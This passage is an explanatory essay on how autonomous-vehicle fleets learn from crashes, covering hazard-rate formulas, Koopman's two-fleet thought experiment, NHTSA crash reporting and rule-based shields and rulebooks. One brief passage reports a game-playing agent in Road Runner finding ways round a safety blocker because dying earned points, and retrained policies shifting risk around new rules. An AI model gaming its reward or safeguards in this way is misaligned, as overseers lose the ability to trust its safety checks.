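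Splitting the same miles among more cars hardly changes this. With 1,000 cars, the ratio at pm = 1 rises from 1.5 to its maximum of 1.58. A bigger fleet helps mainly by driving more miles, which increases pm for every hazard.

Counting only the crashes so far slightly understates the benefit of sharing, because the rule also protects the cars afterwards. At pm = 1, a hazard then causes crashes at 37% of its original rate in a fleet that shares and at 90% in one that doesn't. At pm = 0.1, the figures are 90% and 99%.

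### Koopman's two fleets

In *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon professor who works on the safety of self-driving cars, uses two imaginary vehicles to show how rarity affects this process. Each vehicle meets one unsafe surprise per million miles and is tested for a billion miles. Koopman estimates that road testing would take that many miles if a critical mishap happened every 100 million miles. The distance is about 25 round trips on every road in the world. The first vehicle's surprises come from 100 hazards, and the second's come from 100,000 hazards that are each much rarer.

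| | 100 hazards | 100,000 hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Each hazard turns up once per | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Expected encounters with each hazard | 10 | 0.01 |
| Hazards met in a billion miles | Almost certainly all | About 995 |
| Repeat crashes that fixing prevents | About 900 | About 5 |
| Miles between surprises afterwards | 22 billion | 1.01 million |

The 22 billion comes from the residual-rate formula and is an average. There is a 99.5% chance that no hazards are left at all. Koopman puts it more loosely, writing that with luck all the bugs are fixed. For the 100,000 hazards, the formula gives

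R = 100,000 × 10⁻¹¹ × e^(−0.01) = 0.99 × 10⁻⁶

so the engineers have fixed nearly a thousand real problems and moved the interval between surprises from 1 million to 1.01 million miles. Halving the crash rate would take 69 billion miles, around 300 times what Waymo's cars had driven without a human driver by August 2026.

This is a thought experiment. Koopman had no measurements of how often each hazard occurs, and his slide on the real world puts a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". A distribution has a heavy tail if its rare events are so numerous that together they carry a substantial part of the risk. A blog post on the same argument, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, says only that a heavy tail could defeat a "drive/fail/fix" process.

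Koopman has since become more definite. His 2026 *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* argues that the number of unusual situations is infinite for practical purposes and that companies have spent tens of billions of dollars finding this out. Many of these situations are unfamiliar combinations of ordinary things. His evidence is mostly robotaxi incidents in the news, which show that surprises still happen but not how many kinds remain. He also says that an operator doesn't have to catch every case, only enough of them that people will accept the remaining risk. He thinks that is easily a decade away, if it is possible.

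A fleet with many hazards still to encounter needs a way to handle each one safely the first time. Koopman thinks the industry now relies on remote assistants for this, people who advise a car when it is unsure. They help only if the car detects that it is unsure, and he points out that machine learning tends to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. An assistant may also need tens of seconds to understand the scene, which is far too long to avoid a dog in the road.

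### Does the work of writing rules fall exponentially?

In this model, each first encounter causes one crash and leads to one new rule, so R(m) is also the number of new rules per mile. This lets us check Shperberg and colleagues' prediction that the effort of writing rules will shrink exponentially.

If every hazard is equally common, R(m) is Np · e^(−pm), so the prediction of an exponential decline is correct. It is correct even for Koopman's 100,000 hazards, where the effort halves only once every 69 billion miles. An operator therefore learns little from knowing that the decline is exponential without also knowing its rate.

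But both 2022 papers assume a long-tailed distribution of hazards. The fleet learns to avoid the common hazards early, leaving the rare ones, so the crash rate then falls more slowly. For example, a fleet might face 1 hazard that occurs once per million miles, 10 that each occur once per 10 million, 100 that each occur once per 100 million, 1,000 that each occur once per billion and 10,000 that each occur once per 10 billion. Each group initially causes one crash per million miles.

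| Fleet miles so far | New rules per million miles | Rules written so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 0 |
| 1 million | 4.26 | 5 |
| 10 million | 3.26 | 37 |
| 100 million | 2.26 | 269 |
| 1 billion | 1.27 | 1,695 |
| 10 billion | 0.37 | 7,432 |

The crash rate falls by about one crash per million miles with each tenfold increase in distance. If the fall over the first million miles had continued exponentially, the rate would have been about 1.0 after ten million miles instead of 3.26, and practically zero after 100 million.

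The analysts' yearly workload is R(m) multiplied by the miles driven that year, so it can grow even as the roads get safer per mile. A fleet driving a million miles a year needs about four new rules a year at the one-million mark, while a fleet driving 100 million miles a year needs 127 at the one-billion mark.

The simulator results show a steep fall, but six driving tasks could include few rare hazards. Shperberg and colleagues also write that autonomous vehicles will keep meeting new situations, some of which will lead to avoidable collisions. That prediction is hard to reconcile with an exponential decline, unless they meant only the early phase, when common mistakes disappear quickly under almost any distribution.

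### Estimating the danger from hazards nobody has met

An operator can estimate the residual rate without knowing how many hazards exist. The method is the Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, his wartime colleague in codebreaking. A standard illustration is a naturalist trapping animals. The chance that the next animal belongs to a species not yet caught is roughly the number of species caught exactly once divided by the number of animals caught. For a fleet, the equivalent is

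R(m) ≈ f₁ / m

where f₁ is the number of hazards that the fleet has met exactly once in m miles.

The formula follows from the model above. The number of encounters with hazard i has a Poisson distribution with mean pᵢm, so the chance of exactly one encounter is pᵢm · e^(−pᵢm). Summing this over all hazards gives the expected value of f₁, which equals m × R(m). Dividing that expected value by m gives the residual rate R(m), whatever the individual frequencies are.

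The estimate differs sharply between Koopman's two examples, though each produces about 1,000 unsafe encounters in a billion miles. With 100 hazards, almost every one has been seen several times, and the expected number seen exactly once, f₁, is 0.05. With 100,000 hazards, about 990 have been seen exactly once, so the estimate is 990 per billion miles, or one per 1.01 million miles. The operator can calculate this estimate from its own records, without waiting to see whether the fixes help.

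A fleet that fixes its mistakes never crashes twice from the same hazard, so a list of its crashes would make every hazard look as if it had occurred only once. The operator has to keep counting encounters with each hazard after the fix, for example by logging each time a rule stops the policy from repeating the old mistake. Shperberg and colleagues kept such a count for each rule. f₁ is then the number of rules that haven't blocked their mistake since the crash that prompted them. An operator that retrains its network instead of adding rules has no such count, though it could run the old release on new driving logs to see where it would have gone wrong.

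The estimate also depends on how analysts group crashes. If they treat every crash as unique, f₁ equals the number of crashes, and the estimate implies that fixing the causes would prevent no future crashes. This is correct if each rule learned covers only the crash it came from.

A count of 990 has a random error of about 3%, but small counts are much less reliable. If f₁ is zero, the estimate is zero, although a rate as high as 3/m would be compatible with the data. The formula also assumes that future miles resemble past ones, which is no longer true when the fleet moves to a city with snow. It counts a scraped bumper and a death equally, so an operator would want a separate estimate for severe crashes, where the counts are smallest.

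### Broad rules, near misses and simulated crashes

The most effective way to improve on Koopman's bad case is to write broader rules, so that each crash rules out a larger class of mistakes. Suppose each rule covered 1,000 of the 100,000 hazards. There would then be 100 classes, and the fleet would meet each one once per 100 million miles, as in Koopman's good case. After a billion miles of driving, the fleet would go 22 billion miles between surprises. With narrow rules, it would have to drive a trillion miles to reach the same result.

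It is unclear how many real hazards group together like this. A rule about keeping enough distance to stop covers a dog, a deer and a fallen ladder, provided the sensors detect them. But hazards that depend on context may each need their own rule. Koopman gives the example of a stop sign with a person's hand on the pole. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and then go. If a road worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign round. One broad rule for both would either leave the car stuck at an ordinary junction or send it into roadworks.

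Near misses help by giving the fleet more occasions to learn. If each hazard produces r usable near misses for every crash, and analysts write a rule after whichever comes first, the residual rate becomes

R(m) = Σ pᵢ · e^(−(1 + r)pᵢm)

With Koopman's 100,000 hazards and nine near misses per crash, the fleet still averages only 1.1 million miles between surprises after a billion miles of driving. With 99 near misses per crash, it averages 2.7 million miles, and 99 out of 100 rules come from near misses.

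The same scarcity affects fleets that learn by retraining. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, note that average US drivers crash about twice per million miles, and that a car as safe as a human driver would need about 100 million miles to produce one fatal crash. Nearly all driving data therefore carries almost no information about safety-critical events. Training averages, over many samples, the direction in which to adjust the network. Liu and Feng prove that if only a fraction ρ of samples contribute to this average and the rest cancel out, dropping the rest gives the same average with less noise. If the samples are also equally variable inside and outside that fraction, the variance falls by a factor of at least 1/ρ, which is at least a million if one sample in a million is safety-critical.

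The hard part is deciding which samples to keep. According to Liu and Feng, the program needs to be trained on near misses in which the car's response worked, as well as on crashes. Even in a recording of a crash, the part before the danger arose may be useless for training.

Someone also has to notice the near misses. If a car fails to detect a pedestrian and misses her by luck, nothing prompts it to log the event. When operators do find such a case, Koopman wants them to treat it as a safety problem immediately, since they can't count on luck every time with a larger fleet.

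Simulation can produce rare events on demand. Liu and Feng describe two established techniques, *importance sampling* and *splitting*. In importance sampling, engineers make the dangerous event more common, then correct for the change. Suppose a van brakes hard in one encounter out of 10,000, and the car behind it crashes in 5% of those cases. Simulating 10,000 ordinary encounters would produce about one hard braking and probably no crash. If the engineers make the van brake hard in one encounter out of ten, they get about 1,000 hard brakings and 50 crashes. Each crash counts as 0.0001/0.1 = 0.001 of a crash, because hard braking is a thousand times more common in the simulation than in reality. The estimate is 50 × 0.001/10,000, or five crashes per million encounters, which matches the true rate.

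Splitting leaves the probabilities unchanged and concentrates on runs that come close to a crash. If one run in 100 brings the gap below 10 metres, engineers copy those runs and continue each copy separately. Perhaps one in 100 of the copies gets below 3 metres, and one in ten of those ends in a crash. The overall probability of a crash is then 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/10, or one in 100,000. Engineers can estimate it this way from a few thousand runs per stage instead of millions of complete runs.

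Both techniques are hard to apply to busy streets. Liu and Feng note that the variance of importance sampling can grow exponentially with the number of variables, and that most such methods for testing autonomous vehicles had been limited to simple scenarios when they wrote. Koopman makes the more basic objection that a simulator tests only "things you have thought of". It can combine known elements in ways no car has encountered, but it won't produce a new one, such as the stop sign for crossing fighter jets that Koopman says he has seen on naval air stations.

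Searching for hazards in simulation before launch, even partially, could improve safety more than a lot of driving. If simulation removed 90% of the 100,000 hazards, and the fixes worked on the road, the fleet would start with 10 million miles between surprises. Driving a billion miles and fixing the hazards found along the way would then raise that to 10.1 million.

### Delays, failed fixes and different cars

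The calculations so far assume that a fix reaches every car immediately. If the fleet drives d miles between the crash and the fix, it should expect pd repeats. The earlier fleet of a thousand cars covers 700,000 miles in a week, so the expected number of extra crashes from a one-week delay is seven if the hazard turns up once per 100,000 miles, and 0.007 if it turns up once per 100 million. Operators should therefore hurry most with fixes for common hazards, and can usually spend longer testing fixes for rare ones.

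The exception is a hazard that many cars meet at the same time. Koopman warns about a power outage that confuses robotaxis all over a city and overwhelms the remote assistants. Such an outage breaks the assumption that cars encounter hazards independently. Outages may be rare over a year, but hundreds of cars can make the same mistake within an hour, before an analyst has opened the first recording.

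Attempts to fix a hazard can also fail. If each attempt works with probability q, and the fleet gets another chance only when it meets the hazard again, the exponent changes from −pm to −qpm. With q = 0.5, Koopman's 100-hazard case ends with 148 million miles between surprises instead of 22 billion. Koopman reports that retraining doesn't always fix a known problem, and he speculates that unwanted behavior is harder to remove from end-to-end networks, which learn the whole task from sensors to steering.

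A rule may also be useless to a different car. In *A Rule-Based Shield*, Shperberg and colleagues claim only that "homogeneous" agents can share rules. A following distance calculated for a car's brakes is too short for a lorry, and a rule that relies on a lidar measurement can't run on a car that has only cameras. Hazards also differ between systems. Koopman's team found a perception system that had trouble recognising people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because nobody had trained it in rain or near roadworks. A company that had trained its own system in both conditions would learn nothing from those mistakes.

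Companies with different cars can still exchange descriptions of incidents, and each can check how its own software would have handled them. Koopman recommended in 2018 that the industry share data on scenarios and obstacles. A shared scenario takes more work to use than a shared rule because each company has to find its own mistake and write its own fix.

### Rival companies and public crash reports

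Suppose two companies have each driven 100 million miles and face the same 100 hazards from Koopman's good case. On its own, each would have 2.7 million miles between surprises. If they had pooled their lessons from the start, each would have 7.4 million. In the 100,000-hazard case, pooling would hardly be worth the effort, because two companies with a billion miles each would go from 1.01 million miles between surprises to 1.02 million.

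The gains are also very unequal. For a hazard that turns up once per 100 million miles, a newcomer with a million miles could cut its remaining risk from 99% to 13% by pooling data with a company that has driven 200 million. The larger company's remaining risk would fall only from 13.5% to 13.4%. It would give up a competitive advantage and gain almost nothing, so the companies with the most to teach will probably not volunteer to share.

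US law requires manufacturers and operators to disclose some crash data. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) was issued in April 2025, took effect on 16 June and runs for three years from the date of issue. It requires the companies it names to report a crash if automation was in use at any time from 30 seconds before the impact until the crash ended. They have five days to report if somebody died or went to hospital, if a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, or if an airbag deployed. For automated driving systems, which include robotaxis, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle needs to be towed.

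Robotaxi operators must also send monthly reports of less serious crashes that cause over $1,000 in damage. Below that amount, they have to report damage only if the robotaxi was the only vehicle involved or hit another vehicle or object. The order doesn't require anyone to report near misses, although NHTSA says it can consider incidents without a crash when it looks for defects.

NHTSA publishes most of what it receives, but companies may claim confidentiality for three items: the version of the automation software, whether the car was operating in conditions it was designed for, and the narrative of the crash. Another company would want these items most, because without the narrative it can't tell what the car did wrong, and without the version it can't tell whether a later release still has the problem. The order also doesn't require companies to report how many miles their fleets drive,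 so the data can't be used to calculate p in any of the formulas above. NHTSA warns that its public charts may count some crashes twice.

Tesla's robotaxi crashes show how much the lesson from a crash can depend on its written narrative. In February 2026, CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* reported from public data when the crashes happened, that two had caused minor injuries, and that in the latest five the cars had hit another vehicle or a fixed object. Tesla had asked NHTSA to withhold the rest. When the narratives became public that May, Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reported TechCrunch's finding that a remote operator had been driving in at least two of the crashes. One operator had driven up a kerb into a metal fence, and the other had hit a barricade at a construction site. An engineer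 at another company who saw only "fixed object" might have written a rule about fences for a mistake that the driving software hadn't made. In another of the crashes, a robotaxi hit a dog that had run into the street, which is the hazard Shperberg and colleagues used as their example of a lesson to share.

Companies can still withhold this information. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that Tesla redacted the reasons two of its cars were stopped in live traffic lanes, with driver assistance engaged, when the fatal crashes happened.

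The order was designed to help NHTSA find defects and check that manufacturers recall unsafe vehicles, not to share lessons. The 2025 amendment gives companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes, drops many minor crashes, and ends duplicate reports from several companies about the same crash. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, which seek approval for another three years of data collection, explain that the agency often took several days to follow up on a report anyway and that duplicates had little investigative value. The agency expects the annual reporting burden on companies to fall from 31,319 hours to 19,208. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* welcomed the decision to keep the order but complained that the new version does little about companies that underreport.

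US aviation has separate systems for learning from events that didn't end in a crash. Since 1976 NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects voluntary reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. NASA removes the names and publishes reports in a searchable public database. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly, which gives them a reason to describe their own mistakes. Airlines also pool flight-recorder data and safety reports through the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme, set up in 2007, to look for common hazards without identifying one another.

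In the formula, r is much larger for aviation than for the robotaxi industry, because the whole aviation industry can learn from a near miss at one airline. Voluntary reports don't give reliable rates either, since nobody knows how many events go unreported, but they contain the narrative. Airlines also have less to lose by sharing than robotaxi companies do. Many fly the same aircraft models from the same few manufacturers, so a lesson transfers easily and doesn't reveal how a rival built its product. A robotaxi company's product is its driving software, and a candid account of the software's mistakes would reveal its weaknesses to competitors.

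## When an added rule makes driving less safe

The residual rate never rises in these calculations because every new rule is assumed to be perfect. A rule written after a real crash may forbid the wrong action, and the fleet may then crash more often than before. Shperberg and colleagues predicted a monotonically safer fleet, combining the claim that the set of forbidden actions only grows with the claim that the crash rate only falls. The first claim is true if engineers add rules and never delete them, but the second needs conditions that real roads rarely meet.

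### When more rules can't cause more crashes

If a new rule forbids an action that makes a crash certain, it can't raise the chance that a trip ends in a crash, as long as the policy stays the same and other road users behave as before.

The proof pairs each trip without the rule with a trip that has the rule and the same random draws. The car with the rule draws an action from the policy and draws again only if the rule forbids it. The two trips are identical until the car without the rule takes the forbidden action. That car is then certain to crash, so the other can't do worse. If it never takes the action, both trips end the same way. So whenever the car with the rule crashes, the car without it crashes too. The same argument applies to each additional rule, so it covers the whole database.

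A formula for a single decision shows how much a rule gains. Let p be the policy's probability for the forbidden action and q the chance that this action leads to a crash. Let q̄ be the average chance for the other actions, weighted by how often the policy picks them. The crash rate is pq + (1 − p)q̄ before the rule and q̄ afterwards, so the rule changes it by

p(q̄ − q)

When q is 1, the change is never positive.

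The proof covers the number of crashes but not their severity. At the last decision in the tunnel crash described earlier, the car was 5 metres from the lorry and travelling at 15 metres per second, and every action led to a collision. A rule against braking there would not change the number of crashes. But a car that brakes hits the lorry at 10 metres per second, while one that speeds up hits it at 20, with four times the energy.

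### Crashes that happen by chance

Most actions on a road make a crash more or less likely, not certain. Suppose a car is closing on a slower van with another vehicle close behind. Braking leads to a crash 10% of the time and holding speed 30% of the time. (Real rates would be far lower.) The policy brakes 90% of the time, so the crash rate is

0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 30% = 12%

After a car brakes and then crashes, the analyst writes a rule against braking in that situation. The car now always holds its speed, and the crash rate rises to 30%.

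The analyst is more likely to write a rule against braking than the better rule, which forbids the other action. Braking is the safer choice, but the policy brakes so often that 75% of crashes follow braking. A second crash then leads to a rule against the other action. With both actions forbidden, the shield falls back on a random default.

| Rules in the database | How the fleet gets there | Crash rate |
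|---|---|---|
| None | Start | 12% |
| No braking | 75% of first crashes | 30% |
| No holding speed | 25% of first crashes | 10% |
| Neither action allowed | Second crash | 20% |

The average crash rate is 25% after the first rule and stays at 20% after the second. The set of forbidden actions grows at every step.

An analyst can avoid this error by comparing the action with its alternatives. Replaying each action 100 times in an accurate simulator would produce about 10 crashes for braking and 30 for holding speed, a large enough difference to show that braking is safer. The formula also implies that forbidding an action lowers the crash rate whenever the action is riskier than the average of what replaces it, even if it doesn't always cause a crash. But a broad rule covers many states, and the action it forbids may be the safer one in some of them. For example, waiting is usually safer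 than merging into a tight gap, but it may not be for a car that has run out of slip road.

### A new policy behind the old rules

The proof also assumes that the policy doesn't change, but companies often retrain their policies. When a rule removes some ways of earning reward, retraining pushes the policy toward others.

Suppose a fleet has two crashes per million miles, one from following too closely and one from changing lanes. A perfect rule about following distance removes the first kind, so the rate falls to one, but the cars lose time behind slow vehicles. Engineers then retrain the policy in a simulator where other drivers always make room, and it learns to make up the time by changing lanes three times as often. If each lane change is as risky as before, the fleet now has three crashes per million miles. No car has broken the new rule, and no older rule covers these lane changes.

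Saunders and colleagues saw a version of this in Road Runner, where the program found ways to die that the Blocker missed, because dying earned it points. But this isn't inevitable. In the 2022 road study, the policy kept training under a growing database of rules, and its collision rate still fell almost to zero. Each new kind of mistake caused a simulated crash, which led to another rule, so training exposed the gaps before they could hurt anyone.

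A policy trained behind a shield can also come to depend on it, and may be unsafe if the rule is removed. Shperberg and colleagues note that a shield changes which actions the program explores. If the program never takes a forbidden action, it never experiences the crash that would teach it to avoid that action.

### Other road users respond

The proof's remaining assumption is that traffic stays the same. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives an example in which it changes. A car is travelling at 15 metres per second towards pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead. One of them might stumble into the road whatever the car does. Others want to cross and may step out if the car slows, thinking it is letting them cross. In the example, the severity of a collision is the square of the car's speed at impact.

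| What the car does | Chance that a pedestrian steps out | Severity if one does | Expected severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds its speed | 0.1% | 225 | 0.225 |
| Slows gently | 1% | 175 | 1.75 |
| Brakes to a stop | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| Moves 1 metre sideways | 0.1% | 0 | 0 |

Slowing gently would reduce the expected severity from 0.225 to 0.175 if the pedestrians ignored the car, but because they respond, the expected severity rises almost eightfold. Wongpiromsarn chose these probabilities to illustrate the method, so they don't measure how often people misread a slowing car. The example still shows that a test with recorded pedestrians could approve a rule that makes the street more dangerous.

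The same problem can arise with other drivers. A longer following distance leaves room for someone to cut in. If someone does, the gap is too short again and the car has to brake. Wongpiromsarn also describes a road with a limit of 65 miles per hour where most people drive at 80. Either obeying the limit or keeping up with traffic may increase the risk. A single cautious car has little effect on how people drive or cross the street, but a large fleet might gradually change their habits, and a short trial wouldn't reveal that change.

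### Rules that leave no action

Rules that are reasonable on their own can conflict when a car has to obey them all. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second with traffic on either side, a van 15 metres ahead and a tailgater 10 metres behind, both moving at the same speed as the car. The stopping-distance rule worked out earlier requires a gap of 20 metres to hold that speed, so it forbids the car from holding its speed or speeding up.

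The 2022 study also treated braking as a mistake if the vehicle behind couldn't stop in time. The same arithmetic gives a rule against such braking. If the car slows to 15 metres per second and then keeps braking, it stops after 37.5 metres. A tailgater who takes a second to respond needs 60 metres to stop, so the rule forbids slowing down unless the gap behind is more than 22.5 metres. Other rules forbid both lane changes, so the car has no allowed action left.

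Shperberg and colleagues' shield then chose at random among the unsafe actions, which gives the car a one-in-five chance of speeding up towards the van, probably the worst choice. If the van brakes to 15 metres per second and the car speeds up to 25, the car approaches the van at 10 metres per second. If the car slows down instead, the tailgater approaches it at only 5 metres per second, and for vehicles of equal weight the impact has a quarter of the energy.

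The proof doesn't rule out harm here because neither crash is certain. The van may not brake, and the tailgater may respond faster than the rule assumes. Without the rule about the tailgater, the car would have sensibly slowed down, but adding the rule left that decision to chance.

The number of possible conflicts grows faster than the number of rules. The 28 rules in the 2022 study form 378 pairs, and 200 rules would form 19,900. Checking only pairs can also miss conflicts among three or more rules, such as the one above, which also involves the rules about lane changes.

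### Ranking the rules

A better default would choose the least bad action, which requires ranking the rules by importance. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe a *rulebook*, a set of rules with a ranking, which they used on nuTonomy's self-driving cars. Each rule scores how badly an outcome breaks it, with zero for full compliance. A speed-limit rule might count the seconds above the limit, and a rule against hitting people might measure the energy transferred to their bodies. When the car can't avoid breaking a rule, it can therefore still compare how badly each action would break it.

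Let r(x) denote how badly outcome x breaks rule r. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a higher-ranked rule r′ with r′(x) < r′(y). When the ranking is complete, the better of two outcomes is the one that does better on the highest-ranked rule where they differ, even if it breaks lower-ranked rules more badly. When the ranking is incomplete, some outcomes are incomparable, and the engineers have to choose between them.

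Three incidents show why driving rules need to be ranked. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) describes a Waymo car that swerved out of its lane when a scooter rider fell in front of it, and a Tesla that entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle. Wongpiromsarn mentions a Tesla in Romania that swerved to avoid a person who had fallen into the road and hit an oncoming car. A yes-or-no lane rule would have forbidden all three manoeuvres. If avoiding collisions ranks above staying in lane, and staying in lane ranks above comfort, the Waymo car may swerve but the first Tesla has to drive through the puddle. The Romanian case requires comparing a collision with the person to one with the oncoming car.

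*Minimum-violation planning* searches whole trajectories, instead of single actions, for the one that breaks the ranked rules as little as possible. In an early test reported in *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (2013), an autonomous golf cart overtook a stalled vehicle and then returned to its lane, although continuing through the oncoming lane would have been shorter.

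In *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) explain why planners usually resolve conflicts between rules while driving. Engineers could decide in advance what to do for every combination of conflicting rules, but there are often too many. Adding up weighted penalties is easier, but the right weights vary by situation. If the penalty is 1,000 points for a collision and 1 point for each second of delay, a 17-minute delay is penalized more than a collision.

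Comparing rules strictly in order avoids this but usually takes more computation, because the planner solves one problem for each rank. Halder and colleagues round each score to a limited number of levels and pack the results into a single binary number, so an ordinary solver can look for the smallest value. In decimal, with three rules scored from 0 to 9, a trajectory that hits nothing, leaves its lane slightly and is uncomfortable might get 025, while a comfortable one with a minor collision gets 100. Because of the rounding, the planner ignores differences smaller than one level.

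A ranking of rules can make driving less safe if its priorities are wrong. Censi and colleagues tested an unavoidable collision in which two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead of a car travelling at 9.5 metres per second. When all collisions counted equally, the car swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because that gave it more distance to slow down. When collisions that were the car's own fault ranked higher, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving against the traffic. Ranking by fault may reduce the operator's liability, but here it led to a faster impact, which is hard to describe as safer.

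### Adding a lesson to a rulebook

Censi and colleagues call adding a rule a "potentially destructive operation", because it can reverse choices that the rulebook already makes. They prove that three changes preserve every existing strict preference between outcomes:

- ranking two rules whose order was open
- merging rules of equal rank into one score that rises with each of them, such as a sum with positive weights
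- adding a new rule below all the others

Adding a rule at the bottom of the rulebook preserves the car's older choices because the new rule only decides between outcomes that the others left tied. But most lessons from a crash belong higher up. Suppose the new rule limits braking in front of a tailgater. At the bottom, it would rank below passenger comfort, and the car might repeat the crash to give its passengers a smoother ride. If it were at the top, it could stop the car from braking for a pedestrian. The rule belongs somewhere in between, where Censi and colleagues' theorem no longer guarantees that the older choices are preserved, so engineers have to test them again.

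A rulebook also can't guarantee that the car will never repeat a mistake, since the car may break a rule to satisfy a higher one. This drawback is limited because a shield loses the same guarantee whenever it has to use its default action, and a random default is chosen without regard to the consequences.

nuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules for a limited area. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the driving rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in a dozen ranked groups, down to rare cases such as not scaring farm animals. They wanted public debate and regulation to settle the priorities that affect safety and liability.

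### Recent tests of ranked rules

*Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a planner can apply ranked rules quickly enough to drive. The planner groups nine kinds of rule into four tiers: safety, traffic regulations, comfort and efficiency. It makes a new plan ten times a second and records how far each plan breaks each rule. On a workstation, with a time limit on the calculation, each plan took a median of 28 milliseconds and a maximum of 104 to compute.

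The system was tested on 150 scenarios from Waymo's public driving data, in a simulator where other vehicles react. Its average compliance with 16 safety and traffic rules was within 0.04 percentage points of a replay of the human driver. But compliance with the speed limit fell by 2.3 points, and compliance with two rules about staying on a suitable surface fell by 2.1 and 2.9 points, mainly in the hardest scenarios.

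This planner uses large penalties instead of a strict ranking, so a big enough gain in comfort can outweigh a small breach of a safety rule. The penalties are also squared, so very small breaches add almost no penalty. Twelve of the 25 rules used for scoring, including stopping at stop signs and yielding at crossings, had no term of their own in the planner. Hajieghrary and colleagues describe it as a prototype and don't claim it is formally safe. The simulator gave it exact positions.

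Chang and colleagues tested whether a ranking of rules matches human judgement. They used a rulebook to choose between pairs of trajectories in 92 scenarios, and its choices matched people's preferences about 81% of the time. Individual people typically agreed with the majority about 84% of the time, so a single ranking had little room to do better. Letting the ranking vary between scenarios raised agreement to 86%, though the researchers apparently tuned and scored each ranking on the same comparisons.

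Small changes in a rule's wording also affected the results. One rule requires the whole car to stay on the correct side of the road. When the researchers applied it only to the car's centre, the preferred trajectory changed in 69 comparisons and the deciding rule in 171. These results concern what people approve of, which isn't always what prevents crashes. Neither study added a rule after a crash and measured the effect.

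### Cars that stop too often

False alarms also add up as rules are added. Suppose each rule wrongly forbids a given safe action in one state out of 1,000, independently of the others. With 28 rules, the database wrongly forbids that action 2.8% of the time, and with 200 rules, 18%. If a car has five actions and makes one decision per second, false alarms would block all five about once every two years of continuous driving with 28 rules, but once every 85 minutes with 200. Real rules aren't independent, since one misread shadow could trigger several at once. These figures therefore only show how quickly the problem can grow.

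If the default is to stop, each of these cases leaves a car standing in the road. The guard that Patiño Idarraga and colleagues tested stopped a car in the oncoming lane. The two fatal crashes of stopped Teslas mentioned earlier show how dangerous a stopped car can be, whatever made it stop.

A rule that causes needless stops is worth having only if it prevents more harm than the stops cause. Suppose it prevents one crash per 10 million miles and causes one needless hard stop per 1,000 miles, or 10,000 needless stops for each crash prevented. If more than one in 10,000 of those stops leads to an equally bad crash, the rule does more harm than good. For a hazard that turns up once per billion miles, the limit is one in a million at the same rate of needless stops. Rules against rare hazards therefore need far fewer false alarms than rules against common ones, but analysts have the fewest examples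 to base them on.

Strict ranking can make a car too cautious as well. If the top rule is to minimise the chance of a collision, even a tiny reduction in risk outweighs any amount of progress, and the best plan is usually to stay parked. Wongpiromsarn avoids this by giving each rule a threshold. The score becomes

max(ρ − γ, 0)

where ρ is a measure of the risk and γ is the amount of risk that the designer accepts. All plans below the threshold count as equally good on that rule, so the lower rules can choose between them.

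How the car drives depends on the threshold and the measure of risk. In the pedestrian example, the car holds its speed if the designer accepts a 0.1% chance of a collision, and stops or moves sideways if the designer is stricter. If the designer looks only at the worst case, and accepts a severity of 175 but not 225, the car slows gently, even though that option has the highest expected severity.

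Stopping or swerving can also be the wrong response to somebody else's behaviour. In one of Chang and colleagues' scenarios, several pedestrians walk very close to the car. Their standard rulebook favoured moving away to restore clearance, but most people preferred the car to stay on course. Chang and colleagues suggest distinguishing between gaps that the car closes and those that others close.

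### Narrowing, merging and retiring rules

An operator that finds a harmful rule has to change it, so the set of forbidden actions can shrink as well as grow. Requiring that no change make a recorded crash possible again is more useful than requiring that the set only grow. To check this, the operator has to keep each recorded crash, with variations in speed, distance and road surface, for as long as the fleet drives.

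To *narrow* a rule, engineers add an exception. The rule about the tailgater could forbid slowing down unless another rule also forbids holding speed. The car between the van and the tailgater would then brake, and the operator would be accepting the risk of a rear-end collision. If the road ahead was empty in the crash that led to the rule, the narrower rule still prevents that crash. Reviewers can concentrate on the actions that the old database forbade and the new one allows, because nothing else in the shield has changed. An exception can easily be too wide. One that lets cars pass stationary vehicles to avoid getting stuck could also let them pass a stopped school bus, the mistake that US investigators examined in robotaxis.

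Merging two rules is harmless if the new rule forbids exactly what the old ones forbade together. Often one rule already covers another. For example, a general rule about stopping distances covers a rule against speeding up 30 metres behind a van, so engineers can delete the narrower rule without allowing anything new. Software can search for states where an old rule forbids an action that its replacement allows. Merging rules about dogs and deer into one about all animals is riskier because, although it reopens no old hazard, it may make cars brake for pigeons.

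Merging rules in a rulebook by adding their scores also creates new trade-offs. Censi and colleagues tested a car that had to move into the left lane before turning left at a junction, but a stationary vehicle kept it from changing lanes early enough. They added together two scores, one for changing lanes too close to the junction and one for sharp turns, and the car's path depended on the weight they gave to sharp turns.

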